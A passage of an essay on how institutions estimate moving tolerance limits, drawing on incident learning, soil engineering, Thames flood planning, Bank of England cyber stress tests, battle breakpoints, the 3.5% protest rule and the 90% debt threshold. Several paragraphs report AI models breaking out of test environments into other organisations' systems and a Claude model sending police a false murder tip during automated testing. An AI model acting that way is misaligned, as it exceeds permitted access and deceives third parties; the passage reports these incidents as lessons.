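Some of those patients may not have benefited from the lesson. Ale, Hartford and Slater make this objection to resilience engineering, the school of thought to which Woods belongs, in *Variability*, a 2019 conference paper. People learn by trial and error only after an error, which may be fatal to a person, a group or a company, even if not to society. In their example, a society that can rebuild a collapsed motorway bridge is resilient to such collapses, but they doubt that it should accept a significant chance of one. They also fear that people who trust staff to cope with anything will put less effort into prevention.

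Wildavsky had accepted part of this objection long before, agreeing that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the breakdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident disproved his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He replied that accidents show that risk is part of life. Three Mile Island was an easy case for him because it wrecked a reactor but released little radiation, so the industry could study what had gone wrong and retrain its operators. Chernobyl in 1986 is a harder case because, although engineers learned a lot from it too,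 the nearby city of Pripyat is still empty.

The exception for catastrophes is hard to keep small. To decide which errors an institution can safely make, its managers must judge in advance how far each one could spread, which means estimating a tolerance limit. The estimate can be rough, but managers who knew nothing about the limit could not tell a low-risk experiment from a ruinous one. A bank, for example, can try new software on a hundred customers before trying it on eight million without knowing exactly how many failed payments would cause a panic.

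Defenders of incident learning can reply that institutions can learn from small failures, near misses and drills as well as from disasters. A near miss is an event that would have done serious harm if one more thing had gone wrong. If a bank's fraud check fails for ten minutes and all payments stop, the bank learns that every payment depends on the check, just as it would in a two-day outage. If engineers need 20 hours to restore a ledger in a drill, they will probably need at least 20 in a real attack.

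One institution can also learn from another's failure. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its competitor Anthropic, where nobody had been looking for such incidents, then went through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, describes three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

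Small failures are a poor guide to a large failure that works differently. A bank that meets ordinary withdrawals every day for ten years learns how many customers need cash on a Friday, but very little about a run, in which people withdraw because they see others withdrawing. Similarly, nothing in the Lake Michigan trout fishery's years of good catches resembled its collapse.

Disasters may also come from combinations of failures that have never occurred before. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses accidents in well-tested systems caused by rare and unlucky coincidences. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, a method of calculating how likely such failures are.) In a system with 100 parts that can fail, there are 4,950 pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. Staff can rehearse each failure on its own and some of the pairs, but hardly any of the sets of three. Drills are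 also limited because the organisers choose the scenario and the participants usually know that nobody will get hurt.

### How fast lessons go out of date

A moving limit also makes it harder to learn from incidents. A hospital's records of a crisis ten years ago describe different staff, different equipment and a different mix of patients, so the older an incident is, the less people can learn from it about where the limit is now.

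A simple model, offered as an illustration and not as an estimate for any real institution, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that informative incidents arrive at a steady rate of *λ* a year and that their relevance halves every *h* years. An incident from *t* years ago then counts for 2^(−*t*/*h*) of a new one. Adding up all past incidents gives the effective number

*n* = ∫₀^∞ *λ* · 2^(−*t*/*h*) d*t* = *λh* / ln 2

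where ln 2 is about 0.69. The random error in an estimate based on *n* incidents is roughly 1/√*n*.

With 12 incidents a year and a half-life of five years, the effective number of incidents is about 87 and the error is about 11%. At the same rate but with a half-life of six months, the effective number falls to about 9 and the error rises to about 34%.

The model assumes that incidents are independent, that an incident with half its relevance left carries half the information, and that everybody hears of each one immediately. It also assumes that the spread among single incidents is about as large as their average. If the spread were half as large, the errors would be half as large. In practice, relevance tends to fall in jumps, for example when a hospital replaces its records system. 1/√*n* covers only chance error, so any bias in which incidents people report adds further error.

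Suppose a hospital estimates from past incidents that its emergency department can safely hold 100 patients, and wants to be about 95% sure of staying below the true limit. With an 11% error in that estimate, it could hold up to 82 patients, but with a 34% error it would have to stop at 44, leaving more than half of its estimated capacity unused.

To get the error back to 11% with a half-life of six months, the hospital would need 120 incidents a year instead of 12. Ten similar hospitals could reach that number by sharing their reports. Road safety researchers also pool crashes from a whole country, which works because human bodies are much more alike than hospitals are. Learning from incidents also leaves a hospital with less evidence, because fixing problems prevents later incidents. If the hospital has only two incidents a year as a result, its effective number of incidents falls to between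 one and two, and it will know little about where its limit is.

New technology may be shortening the half-life in some places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. When an operator transfers control of something from people to an AI system, fewer past incidents remain relevant, however good the records are. Nobody seems to have measured the half-life for any of these industries.

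Moving limits are a reason to distrust the lessons of old incidents as well as old designs. Supporters of adaptive planning address this by revising the plan whenever chosen measurements change enough.

### The delay before anyone learns

People can learn from an incident only after they find out about it. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a police site with a form for the public. The model filled in the form as someone who might know something about the case.

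Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

The tip was a nearly ideal incident to learn from because the police website had marked it as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact. The company shut down the testing process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off internet access in its internal testing until it could show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.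 But the spam filter also hid the incident, which a detective following up the tip might have reported in July.

A delay of *d* years multiplies the effective number of incidents by 2^(−*d*/*h*), because each incident has aged by the time anyone can use it. The table applies the 81-day delay in this case to the earlier example of 12 incidents a year.

| Half-life of relevance | Effective incidents, no delay | Error | Effective incidents, 81-day delay | Error |
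|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87 | 11% | 84 | 11% |
| 1 year | 17 | 24% | 15 | 26% |
| 6 months | 9 | 34% | 6 | 40% |

The delay removes about a quarter of the evidence when limits move quickly, but makes almost no difference to the estimate when they move slowly. At 12 incidents a year, it also leaves time for two or three more incidents before anyone corrects the cause of the first, regardless of how fast the limit moves.

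Some incidents take much longer to find. Anthropic's first search in July covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set in which Claude had also had access to the internet. The company found that set in August, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the value of an incident has a half-life of six months, the January incident had lost about half its value before Anthropic knew of it. The company could go back and look because it had kept a written record of what its models did. Most hospitals and banks have no such record of their staff's decisions, so a near miss that nobody reports at the time is usually lost.

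## The case for measuring a moving limit repeatedly

An institution that measures its limit at intervals can find out that the limit has moved without waiting for an incident. It can still design around a moving limit if it has time to act on each measurement before the load reaches the limit. Ground engineers have worked this way for more than half a century. Flood planners adopted a similar approach more recently, and the Bank of England now tests the financial system every two years.

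### Building on ground nobody has fully seen

An engineer digging a deep basement can't be sure how strong the clay is, because boreholes sample only a tiny part of it. Designing for the weakest clay imaginable is expensive, but a design based on average clay is dangerous if the clay is weaker than that. In *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*, the engineer Ralph Peck (1969) described a way to deal with this uncertainty, building on the practice of Karl Terzaghi, the founder of soil mechanics.

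In Peck's method, engineers explore the site well enough to judge the most probable conditions and the worst ones consistent with what they know. They design for the most probable conditions. Before digging, they choose what to monitor, calculate the readings they would expect in each case, and decide how they will respond to each foreseeable bad reading. Then they dig, take readings, and change the design if necessary.

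Engineers might expect a basement wall to lean inwards by 20 millimetres, or by 60 in the worst clay. They could agree to take readings daily instead of weekly once the wall has moved 30 millimetres, to fit extra props at 40, and to stop work and put soil back at 50. The props have to be on site before they are needed. If the clay is as good as expected, nobody uses them, and the builder has saved the cost of a much heavier wall.

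Peck insisted that the method works only where the design can change during construction, and he considered it a grave blunder not to choose the responses in advance. The method also suits ground that gives way gradually, since weekly readings may give no warning if a prop can snap without bending first.

People can also explain away a bad reading. In April 2004 a deep excavation for a railway tunnel beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway collapsed, killing four people. Instruments had shown the wall moving more than the designers had predicted, and the contractor had responded by recalculating and raising the permitted values. The supports were also badly designed. A bank or hospital that raises its limit whenever the load approaches it would be making the same mistake as the contractor.

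### From a threshold to a date

Climate planners used to start with a forecast, such as sea level in 2050, and work out the damage. Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) reversed the order in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level rise*, a study of the Netherlands. They asked how much change the present policy could cope with before it stopped meeting its objectives, and called that point an adaptation tipping point. A policy can reach this point without anything collapsing, as when a dike still stands but no longer gives the protection the law requires.

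Planners use forecasts only after this step, to estimate when the point will arrive. For example, a barrier that can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise would last a century if the sea rose by 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years if it rose by 10 millimetres. A new forecast changes the date but not the 50 centimetres, so engineers don't have to start again each time climate scientists revise their models.

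In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) joined these tipping points into sequences. They drew the options like a metro map, where each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point and planners can change lines at stations along the way. Planners choose early actions that keep later ones possible, and decide which measurements will trigger a change of policy. A city might raise its river walls now and keep a strip of land free of houses so that it can build a barrier there later if it needs one.

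The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012. The plan is designed for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, but includes options that could cope with up to 2.7 metres. It proposes maintaining the existing defences first, raising the river walls later, and having a new or upgraded Thames Barrier ready by about 2070. The agency monitors sea level, the condition of the walls, barrier closures and other indicators, and reviews the whole plan about every ten years.

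In the first full review, in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls would let operators leave the barrier open on more high tides. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, and engineers need time between closures to maintain it. The relevant limit therefore depended on both how often the barrier could close and how high the water might come.

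When the government must decide depends on how long the work takes. If London needed a new barrier by 2070 and it took 30 years to plan and build, the government would have to commit to it by 2040. If faster sea-level rise meant the barrier was needed by 2060, that deadline would move to 2030. A review every ten years could still reveal the change in time, but with little to spare.

The Thames is a favourable case because the sea rises by millimetres a year and engineers can measure both the water and the walls in metres. A bank's defences against hackers can change more in a month than the estuary does in a decade. The hardest test of the Thames plan is also still to come, because the most expensive decision has not yet been made.

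### Limits that money can move

Climate researchers distinguish hard limits to adaptation, which no action can move, from soft limits, which people could move with money or technology they do not yet have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, used this distinction in *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* (2022).

As with pedestrians, the estimate of how much humid heat people can tolerate has changed, though the limit itself has not. People cool themselves by sweating, which works less well in damp air, so researchers measure heat and humidity together as wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Sherwood and Huber (2010) argued that nobody could survive long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C, because the body could no longer lose heat.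 In 2022, Vecellio and colleagues tested young, healthy adults in a heated chamber and found that the participants' body temperatures began to climb uncontrollably at a wet-bulb temperature of around 31°C in humid conditions.

The same limit is soft for a household, which can raise it by buying an air conditioner, at least until the power fails. Most institutional limits are also soft, but whether one can be raised in time depends on how long the remedy takes. If a nurse takes three years to train, the number of trained nurses is close to a hard limit for a country trying to end a shortage this winter, but a soft one if the country has five years. An institution that measures a limit therefore also needs to know how quickly it could raise that limit.

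### The Bank of England's exercises

The Bank of England runs two exercises every two years. One, SIMEX, is a live simulation in which about 40 of the most important financial firms and the authorities work through a realistic emergency together. The other, the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), is a voluntary desk-based exercise in which the Bank gives invited firms a scenario and asks them to report how they would respond. An official explained in a 2026 Bank speech that the scenario assumes the defences have already failed, so that everyone can concentrate on recovery.

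The 2022 test concerned retail payments. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) described the scenario to firms afterwards in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*. An attacker helped by an insider altered payees' details at two firms at once, so that money would go to the wrong accounts. Staff discovered the changes outside business hours. Such an attack is harder to deal with than an ordinary outage, because a bank that restarts quickly may send more money to the wrong people. The bank first needs clean data, probably from the company that runs the payment system.

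The exercise was not pass-or-fail, and firms could adapt the scenario to their own systems. The main lessons were that firms needed a way to make joint decisions at night or at weekends, and had to check together that the alternative payment systems they planned to use had enough capacity. The test also showed the value of emergency cash and overdrafts, and led the Financial Policy Committee to update its end-of-day tolerance for critical payments.

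In 2024 the Bank simulated a suspected cyberattack that disrupted firms' connection to the system for settling trades in government debt. A firm that fears infection can disconnect, but then it can't complete its trades, and other firms may be waiting for the money from them. The Bank asked firms to find out whether they could keep a reduced connection instead of disconnecting completely.

Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), a summary of the Bank's letter. Some thought that partial processing would make the records harder to reconcile later. Others believed that the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritizing some payments. The FCA replied that prioritizing payments that protect financial stability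 was unlikely to break its rules, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived was more likely to break them. With that answer, firms could keep more of the system running in an emergency without buying equipment.

For 2026 the Bank used the same scenario in both exercises, a worldwide disruption at a cloud provider. Firms took part in the simulation in October. On 20 October a power failure at Google Cloud caused a smaller, real disruption at some of them. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, listed Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among the banks whose customers reported problems. Revolut's problems extended to cash withdrawals and transfers, according to Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026). Banks can now compare what stopped working with what they had expected to stop.

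The stress test's findings will take longer. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page lists the launch for April 2026 and publication of the findings for summer 2027. Participants will learn a good deal before then, but other firms may have to wait more than a year.

### How long a margin lasts

Whether a two-yearly test is frequent enough depends on the size of the margin and how quickly it is shrinking. Let *L* be the present load and *T* the present limit, in the same unit. Suppose the load grows at a steady rate *g* and the limit shrinks at a steady rate *e*. After a time *t*, the load is *L* exp(*gt*) and the limit is *T* exp(−*et*). They meet when

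*L* exp(*gt*) = *T* exp(−*et*)

Dividing both sides by *L* exp(−*et*) gives exp[(*g* + *e*)*t*] = *T*/*L*, and taking logarithms gives the time left:

*t* = ln(*T*/*L*) / (*g* + *e*)

A hypothetical institution carries a load at 60% of its limit. If the load grows by 5% a month while the limit shrinks by 1% a month, the load reaches the limit after *t* = ln(1/0.6)/0.06, or about 8.5 months. If the institution is tested every two years, it could pass one test comfortably and fail more than a year before the next. The table gives the months left for other illustrative values.

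| Combined monthly rate, *g* + *e* | Load at 40% of limit | Load at 60% of limit | Load at 80% of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 51 | 22 |
| 2% | 46 | 26 | 11 |
| 6% | 15 | 8.5 | 3.7 |

At 60% of the limit and a combined rate of 2% a month, testing every two years is just frequent enough, but only if the institution can fix the problem almost immediately, which it usually can't. If *m* is the interval between measurements, *r* the time needed to respond, and *t* the time left before the institution reaches its limit, it is safe only when *m* + *r* is less than *t*. With a response time of six months and 8.5 months left, it would have to measure at least every two and a half months.

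The same inequality gives the load at which an institution must act. At a combined rate of 6% a month and with a six-month response, an institution that measures monthly can wait until the load reaches about 66% of the limit. If it measured every two years, it would have to act at about 17%, because 30 months might pass before the remedy was in place. Frequent measurement therefore lets an institution safely use much more of its capacity. Between full tests, it can count attacks or staff monthly, update its estimate of the margin, and bring the next full test forward if the margin shrinks faster than expected.

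A growth rate of 5% a month is plausible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recorded more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, compared with 89 in 2024, according to the Bank of England speech. That is equivalent to steady growth of nearly 7% a month. These figures are only a rough guide to the load on any one bank, because they count serious incidents rather than attempted attacks, and one year's increase may not continue.

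The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a significant increase in cyber and operational risk since December 2025 because of rapid progress in AI, and asks firms and authorities to check whether their ability to recover is still sufficient. The Bank has begun to adjust its testing schedule, and its frontier AI stress test in 2027 will come one year after the cloud test instead of two. In a survey reported by Business Quarter, 88% of responding financial firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, the length of one ordinary testing cycle.

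The formula assumes smooth change. If a bank at 60% of its limit loses half its capacity overnight because a supplier fails, it is over the limit, no matter how recently it measured that limit.

### What an exercise on paper can miss

Frequent measurement also helps only if the measurements are roughly accurate. In the illustration above, if the true limit is 20% lower than the test suggested, the load is already at 75% of it, and the time left falls from 8.5 months to 4.8. In a desk-based test, firms describe what they would do, and their descriptions depend on the same assumptions as their plans. The Bank official acknowledged that plans can work very differently in practice than on paper.

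The FCA and the Ministry of Defence ran an exercise for about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. The scenario combined false satellite navigation signals, damaged undersea cables and a cyberattack on the station where a cable comes ashore. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in a speech that many plans firms had made alone failed once the simulated attack began (YAC News, *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks*, 2026). Firms knew their own weaknesses but were less sure which ones they shared with competitors.

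Firms can each test a shared backup successfully even if it couldn't support them all at once. Suppose ten banks plan to switch to the same emergency supplier, which can serve only three. Each bank tests the switch separately, and it works every time. If all ten lose their main supplier together, seven will have no backup. The FCA has asked firms to test whether a backup would still work if others switched to it at the same time.

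British regulators also test banks' live systems. In the Bank's CBEST programme, testers imitate real attackers and try to break in. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this approach with the American preference for tabletop exercises. The 2025 round found gaps in basic defences. These tests give good evidence of how hard it is to get in, but testers can't corrupt real customers' accounts to see how long payments would stop. A bank still needs simulations and rehearsals on copies of its systems to estimate that.

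Paper exercises can also make a limit look too low, because staff in a real emergency may find solutions that nobody thought of in a meeting room, as with the hospital that put ventilators in its recovery rooms. Voluntary participation is another problem, because a firm that expects to do badly has a reason to decline, and its weakness may be the one that matters most to everyone else. The exercises can still reveal a missing phone number or a misunderstood rule, but they are a poor way to establish that a bank could survive an attack 20% worse than the last one.

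### Slowing recovery as a warning

Even if tests can't locate the limit exactly, there may be signs that it is getting closer. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes one that appears in many mathematical models. As a system approaches certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In Holling's picture of a ball in a bowl, the sides become shallower, so the ball takes longer to roll back.

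Suppose a share *α* of any disturbance is left at the next measurement, and that new random shocks with variance *σ*² keep arriving. In the long run, the variance of the measurements is

*σ*² / (1 − *α*²)

If *α* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even though the shocks are no bigger. Successive readings also become more similar. An observer can look for both changes in ordinary records, without pushing the system to its limit.

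A bank's payment backlog behaves similarly. If the bank can process 100 payments a minute and customers normally request 50, clearing the queue after an hour's outage takes an hour. If normal demand grows to 90 a minute, clearing it after the same outage takes nine hours. A bank that recorded its recovery times after minor faults would see its spare capacity shrinking well before customers noticed a problem on an ordinary day.

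Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. They gradually added largemouth bass to a lake dominated by small fish and compared it with a similar lake they left alone. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. But they knew a change was coming, measured the lake intensively, and had another lake to compare it with, whereas nobody can keep a second banking system for that purpose.

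The signals can miss a threshold. One large shock can push an institution past its limit without any earlier loss of resilience, and a fast-growing load may reach the limit before there are enough readings to show a trend. False alarms are also common. Variance rises when shocks get bigger, even if the limit is no closer.

Searching for warning signals in past collapses makes the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching a threshold and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. Many of these showed apparent warning signals. Evidence from finance is mixed. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined major stock indices in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*. Prices had become more variable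 before crashes, but the researchers did not find the slowing recovery that critical transition theory predicts.

Even a fairly accurate signal gives mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 banks are close to their limits, and that a signal flags 80% of those but also 10% of the others. It would flag 16 banks correctly and 98 wrongly, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. A supervisor could reasonably respond to an alarm by bringing forward the bank's next test, which is fairly inexpensive, but would need much better evidence before restricting the bank's business.

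## Claimed thresholds tested in battles, protests and public debt

If institutions of the same kind all failed at about the same load, a supervisor could look up the number and would have much less need to test each institution repeatedly. People have proposed such numbers in areas ranging from hospital crowding to the morale of bombed cities. Researchers have checked three of them with unusual care: the casualties at which a military unit stops fighting, the size of protest that brings down a government, and the public debt at which an economy slows.

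### Casualties and breakpoints

US Army doctrine counts an enemy unit as suppressed once it has lost 3% of its people or equipment, neutralised at 10% and destroyed at 30%. The army has used these figures for decades, but their origin is unknown, according to Woodford's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*. Military analysts use the term "breakpoint" for the share of casualties at which a unit is supposed to give up the fight.

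In 1954 Dorothy Clark of the Operations Research Office, which did research for the US Army, looked for breakpoints in the records of 44 American infantry battalions that fought in Europe in the Second World War. She first had to decide when a battalion had failed. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is A Breakpoint?* quotes her study on why orders were a poor guide. A commander might halt a battalion because its neighbour was in trouble, withdraw one that could have held out much longer, or order a retreat hours after the real collapse. Clark therefore searched the records for what each battalion had done.

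She analysed 48 failures, most of them battalions that could no longer attack or had to withdraw. She had expected outright collapses to follow very heavy losses, but in the five she found, casualties were on most measures only slightly higher than in battalions that had merely stopped attacking. Four of the five happened in one engagement, in which she thought bad weather, difficult ground and heavy artillery fire had played a large part. The casualty figures were also doubtful, because many men with trench foot or exhaustion were not recorded until after their units had collapsed.

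Wainstein (1986) reports in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance* that Clark concluded a fixed casualty percentage was "a gross oversimplification not supported by combat data". She listed eleven other influences, and the most frequent and powerful seemed to her to be failures of leadership, of communications, and of fire support and reinforcement.

Even if breakpoints vary, they could still follow a known pattern. Many war games are built on this assumption. They use a break curve, which gives the probability that a force will have given up by the time it has lost a given share of its people, much as an injury risk curve gives the probability of a fracture. Before each simulated battle, the computer draws a breakpoint for each side from the curve. The first side whose casualties reach its breakpoint loses.

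Helmbold (1971), in *Decision in Battle*, a report for the research organisation RAND, set out three assumptions behind this procedure. Each side's breakpoint is independent of the other's. The same break curves apply to every battle, whoever fought it and whenever. And the two sides' losses rise together in a fixed relation. If *f*A and *f*D are the shares of their people that the attacker and the defender have lost so far, then

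*f*A = *φ*(*f*D)

where *φ* is the same increasing function in all battles.

Suppose that winning attackers have typically lost 8% of their people and the defenders 16%. Then *φ*(16%) is 8%, and attackers are losing people at half the defenders' rate. The relation must also hold in battles that attackers lose, since nothing in the model changes until one side breaks. If the ratio stays at one half, an attacker who gives up after losing 16% should have faced a defender who had lost 32% and still won.

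Real battles did not follow this pattern. Helmbold used data on 1,080 battles from a historical reference work and found that losers lost about twice as large a share of their force as winners did, regardless of who attacked. In the 933 "open" battles, where either side could withdraw, losers lost 15.8% on average and winners 7.7%. In the 147 "closed" battles, such as sieges, where one side was more or less trapped, the averages were 28.6% and 14.0%.

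This rules out the three assumptions taken together, but not necessarily breakpoints, because the assumption of a fixed relation between the two sides' losses could be the wrong one. Helmbold tried one relation for battles that the attacker won and another for those that the defender won. The overall pattern then fitted better, but individual battles still did not follow it. In open battles, the winner's losses accounted for only 7% of the variation in the loser's. The revised model also could be used only if the winner was known in advance, and a war game is supposed to work that out. The relation between losses appeared to be the same in open and closed battles, and if it was, the break curves had to differ between the two.

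The losing sides' losses also varied widely within each group. In open battles, the standard deviation was 13.5 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Some of this variation arises because the records can include soldiers killed while fleeing or after surrendering. Wainstein's review of 54 actions, from the First World War to the Falklands, found a similar range. Eleven of the units collapsed, surrendered, stalled or had to leave the line, after losses that ranged from almost none to 56%. The other 43 fought on. At Neuve Chapelle in 1915, a British battalion lost 469 of its 700 men in a day and still held together. Wainstein was looking for units with heavy losses, so these cases don't show how often units withstand such losses, but they are hard to reconcile with a single threshold anywhere near 30%.

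The most regular figures in Wainstein's review concern the human body. In a 1976 British Army exercise, soldiers stayed effective for at least nine days on three hours' sleep a night, for five days on an hour and a half, and for three days on none. In Normandy in July 1944, the commander of an exhausted German parachute regiment hid his men and let them sleep for 24 hours before telling headquarters where they were. The regiment then fought outstandingly. The rest had not replaced the men it had lost, so if the regiment had a breakpoint, a day's sleep had probably raised it.

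War games kept using fixed casualty percentages because a simulated battle needs a rule for when to stop, and a share of casualties is easy to compute. Helmbold noted that some analysts with grave doubts about break curves used them for lack of anything better. Fifteen years later Wainstein found that battle analysis still assumed a fixed percentage, and Woodford writes that most existing models and war games calculate breakpoints from casualties. Analysts used such models to judge how much air-delivered weapons would affect a land battle, but a model that ends battles only through casualties will undervalue a weapon that cuts a unit's communications.

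### The 3.5% rule

The best-known number in the study of protest comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan to compile data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a regime. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*.

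In 2013 Chenoweth reported that no government in the data had withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population at its peak. The claim became known as the 3.5% rule and spread widely. A BBC article, *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019), presented it as a threshold at which protests had never failed to bring about change.

A record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems when there are few cases. If 20 movements had each drawn more than 3.5% of the population and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, 20 successes in a row would happen by chance about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

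Chenoweth (2020) cautioned in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that the figure describes a sample of past movements and is "a tendency, rather than a law". A movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine adds Brunei as a second exception. Most of the successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. A tolerance limit should separate the levels of participation a government survives from those it doesn't, and the 3.5% figure does not reliably do this.

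The size of a crowd may also be more a sign of the pressure on an institution than the pressure itself. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth explains that when so many people take an active part, a large share of the rest probably sympathises. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, Chenoweth wrote that only thorough opinion polling could show how much support a movement needs. If organisers can now fill a square more easily through social media, a crowd of a given size may represent less support than it did in 1986.

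The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. The fall could be due to chance or to differences in countries or circumstances. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of mass mobilisation itself had changed between 1900 and 2019.

They estimated the probability that a non-democratic country would be a democracy the next year. The main explanatory variable was whether a campaign for democracy with at least 1,000 participants was under way or had taken place in the previous two years. The model also controlled for income, population and how long the country had been an autocracy. Averaged over the whole period, such campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely, as earlier studies had found.

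The next step was to check whether one model could describe the whole period. Put the *n* observations in order of time, and let *ℓ*j be the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, of the best model for the first *j* of them. If nothing changes over time, the first half of the data should contribute about half of the total, the first quarter about a quarter, and so on. The test tracks the departure from this,

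*B*j = (*ℓ*j − (*j*/*n*) *ℓ*n) / (*κ*√*n*)

where *κ* scales the result to the ordinary random variation in the data. If the model is stable, *B* wanders around zero and has a 95% chance of staying between −1.358 and 1.358 throughout. In fact it was outside those bounds for much of the time from the 1940s onwards, and furthest outside around 1989.

The test can detect a change but can't identify which part of the model changed. Dahl and colleagues therefore let one effect at a time vary over the years and compared the resulting models on a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Letting the effect of mobilisation vary improved the score by 17.4 points, while none of the other changes improved it by more than about 5.

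For most of the twentieth century, mobilisation had no detectable effect on transitions to democracy. An effect appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and was no longer statistically significant by about 2014. The evidence for the peak is stronger than the evidence for the decline. The peak flattened noticeably only when the researchers recoded more than 20 successful campaigns as failures, whereas recoding about 10 failures after 2010 as successes removed much of the decline. Campaigns were rarer before the 1980s, so a small effect then could have escaped detection.

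Dahl and colleagues did not test the 3.5% figure, because their model includes only whether a campaign took place, not what share of the population joined. But if the effect of protest changed this much, a threshold estimated from a century of campaigns combines periods when governments responded very differently.

The result also depends on what counts as giving way. For most of the century, mobilisation made a ruler more likely to lose power, even when no democracy followed. That association faded only around 2010. A government can therefore have different limits for losing its leader and losing its system of rule.

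It is still unclear why the effect changed. Dahl and colleagues compared the timing of the change with several possible causes, and none matched. The average campaign became smaller during the most effective years and larger after 2010. Autocracies with campaigns were richer in the 2010s than in any earlier decade studied, which, if anything, should have helped the protesters. Physical repression was lower in the 2010s than in the 1980s. Leaving out any one region of the world made little difference. The researchers think, but have not tested, that foreign policy and the incentives of ruling elites may explain the change. One possibility is that the United States worried less about elections in friendly autocracies as the Cold War ended.

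Chenoweth thinks rulers have learned to train soldiers and police not to side with the crowd, purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt, borrow troops from allies and share their methods. Learning can't explain why protests so rarely led to democracy before the 1980s. It better fits the figures for rulers losing power, because there the association lasted for decades and then disappeared. But a change in foreign support could have produced the same pattern, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

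### Public debt at 90% of GDP

Economists have looked for a similar limit on what a government can owe. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) put it at roughly 90% of GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year. They sorted 1,180 yearly observations from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 into four groups by debt level. Above 90%, median growth was about one percentage point lower than in the other groups, and mean growth was almost four points lower.

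The brackets had edges at 30%, 60% and 90%, so a threshold could appear only at those values. A fall in growth that began at 110% would still have shown up as a difference between the top two brackets. Reinhart and Rogoff explained in *Debt and Growth Revisited*, a column later that year, that only about 8% of observations lay above 90%, so a much higher cut-off would have left them few cases to study.

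Politicians treated the number as firmer than that. A budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 called the research "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% harms growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) reanalyzed the research using Reinhart and Rogoff's own spreadsheet in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

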